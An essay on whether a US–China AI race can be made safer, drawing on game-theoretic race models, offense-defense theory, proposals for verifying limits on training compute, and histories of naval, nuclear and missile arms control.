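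In an early model, *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), the team with the best performance always wins, and safety work reduces performance. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) restates the earlier model's result for two states that know each other's strength. The leader's safety level, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster, equals its lead divided by the enmity between the states, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity measures how bad it is for a state if its rival wins safely, and at an enmity of 1 this is as bad as a disaster.

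Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that when enmity is high, an AI race can be more dangerous if rivals can see each other's strength than if they can't. In their model, the chance of disaster is 80% with an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, it falls to 60%. If the two states are exactly equal, neither does any safety work and disaster is certain.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to this model and find that the danger of openness depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. States that reveal their strength may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. The second effect is larger in very decisive races, so openness is more dangerous than secrecy in those races and safer in less decisive ones. More decisive races are also usually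 more dangerous in themselves.

Their model supports Drexler most clearly in an unrealistic case, where states don't know even their own strength. The race is then always at least as safe as when each state knows only its own strength, because states hesitate to cut corners when they can't tell whether it would help them. Real governments know something about their own laboratories, and Emery-Xu and colleagues consider it more realistic that each state knows only its own strength. In that case, a state that knows it is weak takes the biggest risks. The danger also grows if the losing state's experiments can cause a disaster as well as the winner's, because each side bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival.

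These results complicate Sarah Kreps's argument, in her volume with colleagues, that quick and open development would reduce miscalculation. Clearer information would calm two rivals who learned they were far apart, but it could alarm rivals who learned they were nearly level in a race where a small lead would be decisive.

Uncertainty can also make both sides too optimistic. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is stronger. One might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its computer systems. In Fearon's bargaining model, two sides bargain over a prize worth 1. If each thinks it has a 75% chance of winning a war and would lose 0.2 by fighting, even if it won, each will demand at least 0.55 of the prize, and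 no division can satisfy both. Drexler's argument requires governments to recognize how uncertain they are, which confident governments often fail to do.

Other governments respond to uncertainty by planning for the worst. An official who assumes that the rival will race in effect sets the chance of its cooperation to zero, which makes racing the best reply in both Drexler's table and the RAND model. Drexler himself gives a reason to expect this response when he says that efforts to deter a rival become indistinguishable in practice from efforts to dominate it. A state that is unsure of winning needs less trust in its rival to cooperate, but it also has less trust when it is unsure how the rival will act.

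Drexler concedes much of this. He writes that governments, and agencies within the same government, may read the same situation in conflicting ways, and that diplomacy can't entirely remove the danger of miscalculation. By his own account, the restraint also lasts only while both sides are unsure who is ahead. A state that became convinced it was losing might turn to extreme measures, such as a nuclear explosion high above the sea near its rival's coast, which could disable data centres far inland without directly killing anyone.

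The outcome also depends on how quickly rivals notice each other's restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competitors who can each stop permanently. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point. If they find out too slowly, each may expect the other to continue, and both can keep racing even though this always ends in disaster.

They then let each competitor suspect that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. With little trust, the race always ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to the end. With high trust, rational competitors almost always stop. Faster detection can make matters worse at moderate trust, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes worthwhile again. Partial transparency could therefore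 help less than either side hopes.

### Who leads, and by how much?

Many of these predictions depend on how far ahead the leader is. The table below uses the formulas by Roussel and colleagues for a winner-takes-all race in which a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good (C = 2). The first column gives the leader's chance of winning if both sides are equally careful. The other assumptions are the same in every row.

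| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's best choice | Follower's best choice | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no leader) | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause if the rival pauses | Both pause or both race |
| 73% | Pause if the rival pauses | Race | Both race |
| 88% | Pause | Race | Only the follower races |

Cooperation is hardest here when one side has a modest lead, because the follower has too little to gain from a joint pause and the leader is not far enough ahead to ignore the follower. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links unsafe choices to being behind.

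Other models agree that the follower's position matters but differ on when it is dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that if the follower is not very capable, or the rivals are only moderately hostile, the follower avoids risky technology until it catches up. Related work by the same group found, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, that a larger gap between leader and follower raises the risk between bitter enemies and lowers it between milder ones.

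Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a bargain in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can hold without outside enforcement because either side would lose by leaving it. But when the rewards for being first are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small.

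Governments would therefore need to know the gap between the United States and China to tell which prediction applies to them. In late 2026 they can estimate it only roughly. President Trump insists that the United States is leading China and will continue to. That may well be true of released models, but developers also keep internal models that outsiders can't test. Fudenberg and Koh find that this kind of secrecy makes a slowdown harder to sustain, because a competitor can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

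Tests of AI capability are another source of error. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes current assessments as imprecise and often wrong. A gap in months between two countries' best models is also a poor guide to their chips, factories or military use of AI, and theft could close it quickly. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials who had access to far more than public test scores.

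Washington may also be wrong about China's intentions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is correct and the game is a stag hunt, the United States could start the race it fears by assuming that China is already racing.

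## Can rivals defend themselves and check each other's promises?

The United States would have less need to guess about China if it could check what Chinese developers were doing, and a wrong guess would do less harm if it could defend itself against the consequences. Drexler's argument depends on both verification and defence, because abundance alone would not protect a weak state from a strong neighbour.

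### Jervis's four worlds

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked why the security dilemma makes war more likely in some periods and has little effect in others. He argued that this depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The combinations of these two conditions give four possible worlds.

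| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **States can't tell the weapons apart** | Most dangerous: even peaceful states arm like aggressors, and striking first pays | Arming alarms neighbours, but it protects a state more than it threatens them |
| **States can tell the weapons apart** | Peaceful states can avoid alarming each other, but aggression can succeed | Safest: peaceful states can protect themselves openly, and aggressors give themselves away |

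The balance between attack and defence depends partly on how much each costs. Suppose a state's rival spends an extra $100 million on weapons. If the state can restore its safety with $50 million, and the rival needs only half of that to respond, each round of spending is half the last and the combined total levels off at about $200 million. If every dollar of weapons takes $1.50 to offset, each round is larger than the last and spending keeps growing unless something else stops it.

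Being able to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones also gives states time to react, because an aggressor has to build offensive weapons before it can attack. But few weapons are defensive in every use. Even anti-aircraft missiles, which look harmless to a neighbour, can support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield.

Jervis thought beliefs could matter as much as technology. Before 1914, Europe's weapons favoured defence, but its leaders believed attackers would win quickly, so they armed and mobilised as if they lived in the most dangerous of the four worlds.

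### Drexler's route to the safest world

Drexler claims in a footnote to *Coercive Cooperation* that advanced AI can move rivals from the most dangerous of these worlds towards the safest. States would deploy huge numbers of weapons useful only for defence, and would let each other verify this. For example, the neighbour of the country with ten million interceptors fears that the factories could switch to attack drones. The neighbour might confirm that the interceptors lack the range to cross the border, that their software rejects ground targets, and that the factories make nothing else.

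In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler predicts the order in which the necessary abilities will arrive. Provably secure software comes first, because AI is improving quickly at programming and proving theorems. Structured transparency, which reveals agreed facts to a rival while keeping other information secret, comes next because it needs software that both sides can trust. Mass production takes longer because factories are harder to develop than programs or sensors. Once the factories exist, states can deploy and adapt new systems on a large scale. Overwhelming defences come last because they depend on everything else. Drexler thinks fast progress could shorten the gaps between these stages but not change their order.

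One objection is that many new weapons favour the attacker, as when a cheap drone destroys an expensive ship. Drexler replies in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* that such comparisons assume the two sides deploy similar amounts of offence and defence. If stopping one attack drone takes five interceptors, a country with ten million interceptors can still stop two million drones.

However, a rival with the same implementation capacity could build 20 million attack drones. A much richer state might outbuild its rival, but then only the richer state would be safe. For both to be safe, both must limit their offensive forces, and each must be able to verify that the other has done so. Drexler pairs mass deployment with verification, so his point about scale is a reason to want an agreement but can't replace one.

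### What happens when both sides build more

Without such an agreement, AI might multiply attack and defence by the same amount. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this growth often helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their simplest example is an invasion. An attacker can strike at any of ten points along a border. It needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through, and each side can fit at most one unit of force at each point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. If each side has one unit in total, the attacker gets 0.8 units through. With two or three units each, it gets 1.2 through. With four, it gets only 0.8 through, and with five it gets none, because the defender is then strong enough to hold every point.

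Cyberattacks follow a similar pattern in a second model. Attackers look for flaws that defenders haven't found, and each side searches at random. If both search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, which helps the attacker, but if both search thoroughly, the defender finds nearly everything the attacker does. The second column below applies the model's formula to a system with 1,000 flaws. The third does the same but assumes that defenders repair only half of the flaws they know about.

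| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, if owners repair all they know | Flaws the attacker can use, if owners repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 95 |
| 50% | 250 | 375 |
| 90% | 90 | 495 |
| 100% | 0 | 500 |

In the third column, better searching for flaws never comes to favor the defender. AI can enormously speed up finding flaws, but repairing them also means testing the repair and installing it on every affected machine, some of which may be running a hospital or a power station. A country could therefore have excellent AI for finding flaws and still become easier to attack.

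Even good repair may not keep attackers out. If both sides found 99% of the flaws and owners repaired all they knew of, the attacker would still have about ten to use. The American and Israeli Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear plant used four. The Volt Typhoon break-ins suggest that real defenders are far from the bottom of the table. The AI Security Institute's simulations also showed that AI can now carry out parts of an attack.

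Garfinkel and Dafoe mention one effect that could help defenders sooner. Attackers' and defenders' automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would leave attackers with fewer that defenders have missed. Drexler's remedy goes further, because software that AI has proved correct would have no flaws of the kinds the proof covers. That is a reasonable hope for new software, but states would also have to replace an enormous amount of old code. And because a proof shows only that a program does what its designers specified, it gives no protection against a mistaken specification, a compromised chip or an employee who hands over a password.

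Missile defence is even less favourable. Suppose each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, and the defender fires two at each. One missile in a hundred gets through, so an attack with 100 missiles produces one hit on average. If both arsenals grow a hundredfold, an attack with 10,000 missiles produces 100 hits. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever launch enough interceptors to reverse this, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

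Drexler's argument about scale has some force, since five interceptors per missile would cut the expected hits from 10,000 missiles to 0.1. But that estimate assumes that interceptors fail independently. If there were a 1% chance that a shared software fault would disable all of them, the expected number of hits would rise to about 100, and building more interceptors would not reduce it.

Drone swarms may be easier to stop than missiles. Defensive drones can hover in one place, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn, so enough of them might saturate the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain, and expect larger swarms to help attackers before they help defenders. Building ten thousand interceptors might therefore only start an arms race, even if ten million might keep a country safe.

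Biological weapons are different because a pathogen can spread by itself, so the number of weapons matters much less. Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* suggests that even if nobody could halt an engineered pandemic, AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and prevent anyone from making the pathogen. The monitoring would have to be almost perfect, because even if it caught 99.9% of attempts, a thousand attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Drexler admits that surveillance on this scale suggests a dystopia, although he thinks any realistic way of governing such power will need advanced AI. A state would have less reason to attack a rival with a disease that could infect its own people, so this threat may come mainly from terrorists or accidents.

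### Shields that help an attacker

Better defences can make nuclear rivalry more dangerous, because a weak shield is most useful to the side that strikes first. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a shield that can stop 100. If its rival launched everything, 900 would still arrive. But if the shield's owner struck first and destroyed 920 of the rival's warheads on the ground, the shield could stop the remaining 80.

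Jervis pointed out that nuclear deterrence reverses the usual roles of offense and defense. Missiles on hidden submarines, which can destroy cities but are poor at destroying other missiles, help keep the peace, while missile defenses over cities and sensors that can find the submarines threaten it. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses anti-missile systems to argue that defensive inventions don't bring peace by themselves, and gives more credit to statecraft.

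Drexler wants rivals to deploy defences together, so that neither has a shield while the other has none. But two weak shields could be worse than one, because each side might then hope to survive a war by starting it. Two complete shields would remove that temptation, but if no missiles could get through, poorer states would lose the nuclear protection that Fearon described and would again have to fear their rivals' armies and factories. For defences to be stabilising, they probably have to cover every serious form of attack at once, since stopping one weapon may otherwise expose a state to another.

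*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one, because they then need costly forces to deter attacks and any war is large. When offence has a very strong advantage, wars are likely but shorter and less costly. In this model, moving from a very strong offensive advantage to a strong defensive one is dangerous because states would have to pass through the worst conditions on the way.

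In Drexler's sequence, mass production comes before overwhelming defence, which adds to the danger. For a time, states could make almost any weapon in vast numbers but could not yet stop such weapons. A state that saw its rival building defences faster than it could might also attack before those defences were complete, for the same reason that declining powers start preventive wars.

Jervis favoured splitting large bargains into small steps, so that neither side could lose much if the other cheated. This works well for reducing stockpiles but less well for building defences, which may be worth little until they are nearly finished. Garfinkel and Dafoe observe that a wall along a whole border is much more than twice as effective as a wall along half of it.

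Transforming their forces quickly would shorten the period in which states are exposed. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler suggests that states might do this in years, or possibly months. But a rival would then have only months to work out whether the new factories were making defensive or offensive weapons.

### Checking a training run without seeing the model

Rivals would therefore need good ways to check each other's promises long before their defences were ready. In *Security without dystopia*, Drexler (2024) proposes controlling exactly which information rivals share, so that a state can give assurances about its forces without revealing everything. The same idea applies to AI development.

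Suppose the United States and China agree that no training run may use more than 10²⁶ operations, and the United States wants to confirm that a Chinese developer has complied. The developer has 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together the chips perform about 7 × 10²³ operations a day, so they could reach the limit in 145 days. The check below draws on methods described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

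1. Before training starts, inspectors count the chips and attach sealed devices that record network traffic and power use. Experts from both countries examine the devices first, so that neither side can hide a spying tool in them.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model. It keeps the copies and gives the inspectors only a cryptographic fingerprint of each, which is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the copy.
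3. The developer declares that the run took 72 days and used 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the limit.
4. A small group of computers that both sides have inspected and locked repeats randomly chosen parts of the run, inside China. It reports only whether the results match the fingerprints. If the developer has faked 1% of the record, testing 300 parts gives a 95% chance of catching it.
5. The inspectors compare the declared run with the recordings. If the chips were busy for 145 days, the developer has to account for the other 73 in the same way.

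The United States learns that the declared work explains what the chips did and that the run stayed within the limit, without seeing the model, the training data or the code.

This procedure covers only data centres that the inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres, or large numbers of chips scattered over many sites, as a separate task that needs other methods. Timing also matters, because a check that finds a violation after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Here the developer could go from nothing to the limit in under five months, so a yearly inspection would be almost useless.

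The procedure would reveal some secrets even if it worked perfectly. Daley notes that monitoring could show how fast a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. In five years, AI might also be able to extract more information from records that look harmless now.

### Why states turn inspectors away

Leaks of this kind have probably prevented many arms control agreements. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) starts from the puzzle Fearon raised about war. Arming is expensive, so rivals should prefer a deal that leaves them equally strong for less money. Fear of cheating can't fully explain why they seldom make one, because a state could prove its honesty by letting its rival inspect anything.

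A rival that can inspect anything also learns how to attack. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the deal. If no level of openness meets both conditions, the states make no deal, even though both would gain from one.

Iraq before 2003 is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons of mass destruction, yet he obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed it. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden his weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so a thorough search for weapons would have shown his enemies how to reach him. American officials mostly took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Coe and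 Vaynman find the same conflict between transparency and security in great-power arms talks between the world wars and during the Cold War. Together with Iraq, these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

One of their results strongly supports Drexler. If monitoring revealed nothing useful except whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. States could then monitor each other as closely as they needed without endangering themselves. Structured transparency is meant to make this kind of monitoring possible, and it has worked on a small scale. In the 1980s, American negotiators devised a sensor for a Soviet missile factory that would show whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

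An AI data centre is harder to inspect than a missile factory. Daley places it between missile silos, which are fixed and easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where the same tank can brew beer or grow a weapon. Large data centres are visible and use a great deal of power, but the same cluster may both train a commercial chatbot and analyse intelligence. Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between transparency and security to be worse in closed societies, where inspectors would find more that the government wanted to hide. This would make agreements with China more difficult.

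Better technology doesn't necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools that improve monitoring can also improve espionage. Daley describes how this could create a cycle in the case of AI. A state that fears spying gives its rival less data, which leaves the rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement then use that uncertainty to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying.

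Rivals also have to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable, and they cannot settle this by measurement. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley observes that both numbers were political judgements.

Strong defences would make verification easier because a hidden violation would do less harm. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, since a few secret weapons would change the balance less. A country that could stop two million drones could tolerate some doubt about a few thousand. But if Drexler is right about the order in which these abilities will come, states will need the closest monitoring while their defences are still weak.

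### What states could verify, and when

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident about each other's large-scale AI work. They propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

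States could use the human methods fairly soon, because they have precedents and need little new technology. It is unclear how well they would work. If each independently had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, together they would have a 66% chance. That might deter a state with little to gain from cheating, but not one that expected a decisive strategic advantage.

The technical methods could be much more precise, but Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around them until research advances substantially. Many of the devices have yet to be built or thoroughly tested. Engineers still need reliable ways to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design, to detect code and data made to fool the checks, and to protect servers against tampering. Old chips without good security might need replacing.

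Suppliers are another problem, since the United States and China would hardly rely on each other's monitoring chips. Drexler thinks confidence can grow from an imperfect start, with different systems checking each other. This seems plausible as long as the systems don't share a hidden weakness.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines several possible agreements. IAPS, a research institute whose staff contributed, says the analysis makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics to keep its conclusions robust. The Initiative describes an ideal scheme as one that shows compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. A Lawfare article that builds on the report calls verification possible but "not trivial".

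How soon any of this could be ready depends heavily on whether governments start work before they need it. Baker and colleagues recommend research funding, trial programmes and teams that try to defeat the proposed systems. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods for monitoring a ban on nuclear tests. Daley thinks that would be too slow for AI and suggests short rounds of joint testing, which could begin unofficially before any treaty talks.

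He also considers an easier bargain in which states declare their largest training runs in advance but accept no limit on them. Each side would get some warning and could keep developing AI. But a leader that expected a small head start to become permanent would have no reason to give its rival that warning.

The most serious gap may be that powerful AI could stop needing large data centres. Baker and colleagues deal with projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations would need about 4 × 10²⁴. The 20,000 chips in the example could train it in a little over five days, and about 740 chips could do it in the original 145 days. The agreed limit would still be in force, but it would no longer restrict the ability people were worried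 about.

Negotiators could lower the limit each year, but they would then have to inspect more and more ordinary businesses. Daley adds that developers can improve a finished model by giving it more computing power when it answers, which requires no new training run to declare. He considers limits on training a useful warning for the near future and expects monitoring to change its target as the technology changes.

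Weapons production may remain verifiable for longer than AI training. Better algorithms can reduce the size of the data centre needed for training, but ten million attack drones still require materials, factories and storage space. An agreement about military forces might therefore outlast one about training runs. It would offer much less protection against cyberattacks or engineered diseases, which need no large factory.

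## What do past arms races show?

Governments have tried to limit battleships, atomic bombs, missiles and germ weapons. Some of these efforts slowed an arms race, in which rivals build up their forces in response to each other. Others failed before any limits took effect. These efforts are the closest available evidence of how the United States and China might handle AI, although several concern weapons that, unlike AI, have no civilian use.

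### Are races followed by war?

The modern statistical debate began when Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He fitted a smooth curve to each country's arms spending, worked out how fast it was growing before the dispute, and multiplied the two growth rates to get a score. A high score was supposed to mean that both sides were arming quickly. Wallace found that 82% of disputes with high scores became wars, compared with 4% of the rest.

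Diehl (1983) replied in a paper also called *Arms Races and Escalation*. He could not reproduce Wallace's scores. Multiplying growth rates also gives two countries whose spending is growing at 10% the same score as a pair growing at 50% and 2%, although only one country in the second pair is really arming. Wallace had also split the world wars into many pairs of countries and counted each pair as a separate case. Diehl's own count of disputes from 1816 to 1970 shows a much smaller gap.

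In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tried to settle the matter by combining different measures of an arms race with different lists of disputes. The link with war held in every combination, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. The last row of the table gives one of her results, based on Diehl's measure.

| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
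|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

If arms races made no difference, a gap as large as Diehl's would turn up by chance about 30% of the time, and one like Sample's about three times in 10,000. Sample also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had classed as peaceful were between countries that went to war within five years.

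All three studies look only at disputes, so they miss any race that deterred both sides from having one. For example, 100 pairs of rivals that race might have 10 disputes, 3 of which become wars, while 100 pairs that don't race have 50 disputes, 5 of which become wars. Racing would then look three times as dangerous per dispute (30% against 10%), even though the racers fought fewer wars.

Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by identifying arms races between long-term rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely. This is evidence against the old idea that preparing for war generally keeps the peace.

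Sample's finding still doesn't show that arms races cause wars. Bitter rivals are more likely both to arm and to fight. Suppose they have a 25% chance of war and mild rivals have a 5% chance, whether or not they race. If 80% of racing pairs are bitter rivals but only 20% of other pairs are, 21% of the racing pairs would go to war, compared with 9% of the others. That is close to the gap Sample found, even though racing has no effect in this example. Causation could also run the other way, because a government that expects a war will prepare for it.

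Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests of whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues tried to control statistically for hostility and still found a link. Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011), in *Just Part of the Game?*, examined rivalry as a common cause of both. They found that arms races happen mostly within long rivalries and that the added danger of war appears mainly in the later stages. Racing therefore probably makes an already bad relationship somewhat worse. Even in Sample's figures, about three-quarters of the disputes that followed a race did not become wars.

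### When arming makes sense

Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, argues that these studies should instead examine whether arming was a state's best option given its situation. If a state faced an aggressive neighbour and had no better way to protect itself, arming was sensible even if war followed, because the danger came from the neighbour. Glaser blames only "suboptimal" races, in which a state armed despite having a safer option.

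The 1930s are the usual example of countries arming too little. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* blames the Second World War on the failure of Britain, France and the United States to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan. But Hitler felt time was against him, which is the motive for preventive war. So rearmament can be the right policy and still create a dangerous period before it is complete.

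Glaser's test is hard to apply during an arms race because it depends on what the rival really wants. According to a review published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence, Glaser applied the test to cases including the German navy before 1914, the Japanese navy between the wars and the American nuclear arsenal, and judged almost all of them suboptimal.

### Britain and Germany, 1898–1914

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz feared that Britain could keep Germany from becoming a world power. He planned a fleet two-thirds as strong as Britain's, hoping to force the British to treat Germany as an equal (Bönker, 2015, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*). His colleague Eduard von Capelle reasoned in *The Goals of the German Battle Fleet* (1911) that Britain was less able to afford a race than Germany, so it would have to seek an agreement. The British feared that losing control of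 the North Sea would expose them to invasion or starvation.

Britain knew a lot about what Germany could build. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* describes how British naval attachés toured German shipyards and even the Krupp works, which made the guns. Guns and their mountings took longer to make than hulls, so Krupp's capacity largely determined how fast Germany could produce battleships. One attaché estimated in 1906 that six German yards could each finish a large battleship within two years.

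Britain could not tell what Germany had decided to do. In late 1908, reports reached London that Germany was secretly ordering ships ahead of its published timetable. The British expected to have 18 modern capital ships by the spring of 1912, against 13 German ones. If the reports were right, Germany might have 17, or even 21. The public demanded eight new ships ("We want eight and we won't wait"), and after months of argument the cabinet agreed to a large building programme. Some historians who doubt the reports point out that Germany did not speed up its shipbuilding in the end.

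Sharing information might have calmed the British. *Pulling Away from the Precipice* (Seligmann, 2024) recounts that in 1910 the attaché Hugh Watson promoted an exchange of shipbuilding data so eagerly that the Foreign Office reprimanded him for meddling in politics. In April 1911, the Evening Post reported that the two governments had agreed to an exchange in principle (*Germany and Britain*, 1911). Two weeks later, a member of Parliament asked whether it would take place before or after the yearly naval budget was presented, and the minister could not tell him (Hansard, 1911). The two governments never carried it out.

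Britain won its naval race with Germany because it was better able to pay for ships. Its Liberal government raised taxes to build more, while German governments struggled to do the same. By 1914 Britain had 45 modern capital ships in service or under construction, and Germany had 26.

Winston Churchill, who took charge of the navy in 1911, tried to turn this lead into an agreement. He said Britain would build two ships for every extra German one, but if Germany cancelled the three it planned for 1913, Britain would cancel five. He repeated the offer of a "naval holiday" twice in 1913, and estimated that the last version would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years.

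Germany refused each time. Maurer (1997), in *Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I*, attributes the failure to incompatible aims, since British leaders wanted to remove the naval threat and Germany wanted a powerful fleet. Maurer's separate article on Churchill adds that Tirpitz feared the German parliament might like the idea. British diplomats also opposed it because they thought Germany would negotiate dishonestly.

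Bönker concludes that the naval race did not cause the decision to go to war in 1914. But it left Britain and Germany hostile, and losing it added to the German elite's panic about decline. Without that panic, Germany would not have gambled as it did that July. Churchill's policy was to stay far enough ahead to discourage a rival. Britain therefore won the race, but it did not get an agreement, and Germany did not accept defeat.

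### The Washington treaty and its collapse

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning or building costly new battleships. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming ships that each country should scrap. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, 90 days of bargaining followed. The main result was a limit on battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan.

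Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage, not 60%. Its planners assumed that an attacking fleet needed about one and a half times the defender's strength to win. The American fleet would fall short of that at 70%, with 1.43 times Japan's strength, but exceed it at 60%, with 1.67 times. No ratio could both let the Americans win a war near Japan and let the Japanese feel safe from one. The negotiators got around this by also banning new fortifications on many Pacific islands, so an American fleet would arrive far from any good base. The ban made an attack harder without either side adding a ship, and it is probably the closest precedent for the defensive stability Drexler wants.

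Battleships were too large to hide, so the treaty could work without inspectors. A cruiser's weight is much harder to judge by sight, and several navies later built cruisers above the agreed limit. American codebreakers also read Japanese telegrams during the talks, so Hughes knew how much Japan would concede. For several years the treaty worked as intended. Navies scrapped ships and governments cut naval budgets, although the admirals put more effort into cruisers, submarines and aircraft carriers, whose numbers the treaty limited loosely or not at all.

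A conference in 1927 failed to limit cruisers. In 1930 Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, accepted a compromise that gave Japan almost 70% of American strength in smaller warships overall, but less in heavy cruisers. His naval staff fought it, and a gunman shot him soon after he won approval for it. Opponents of the treaties then drove their supporters out of influential posts in the navy. Japan demanded full equality, and its delegates walked out of the last conference in January 1936.

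By then, most of the reasons for keeping the treaty had gone. Governments in the 1920s thought that cutting military spending would help their economies, but by the mid-1930s building warships looked like a way out of the Depression. The countries had also come to care about how their fleets ranked against each other, with Japan determined to be equal and Britain and the United States determined to stay ahead.

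### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs, and its officials knew this monopoly would not last. They had concluded that inspections alone could not prevent a nuclear arms race. A plant that makes fuel for reactors can also make material for bombs, so a country that owned one could switch it to bomb material at short notice. The plan Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations that June would therefore have put an international authority in charge of all the dangerous work, starting with the uranium mines. No country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working.

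The Soviet government feared that the American plan would make the United States' atomic monopoly permanent and let foreigners search a closed country. It proposed instead that states ban and destroy atomic weapons first and settle the controls later. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before it knew whether inspectors would be let in.

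This was a commitment problem, and small steps could not easily solve it. Even a modest first step, such as disclosing where the Soviet laboratories were, would have given American bombers a list of targets. This is the conflict between monitoring and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

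Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, so a better-drafted plan might also have failed. But a country that leads in AI and offers to share control only after every other country has opened its laboratories would be making a similar offer, and could expect its rivals to refuse.

### Missiles and the treaties that limited them

By the late 1960s both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles. Each feared that the other's defenses would make a first strike more tempting, or at least force it to build more missiles to get through them. The 1972 ABM Treaty limited each side to two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a later protocol cut this to one site.

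The two sides checked compliance with the treaty by satellite, because a national missile defence needs huge radars that take years to build. In 1983 American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty prohibited one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. One radar could not defend the country by itself, so the United States could protest for those six years without putting itself in danger. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against smaller countries' missiles.

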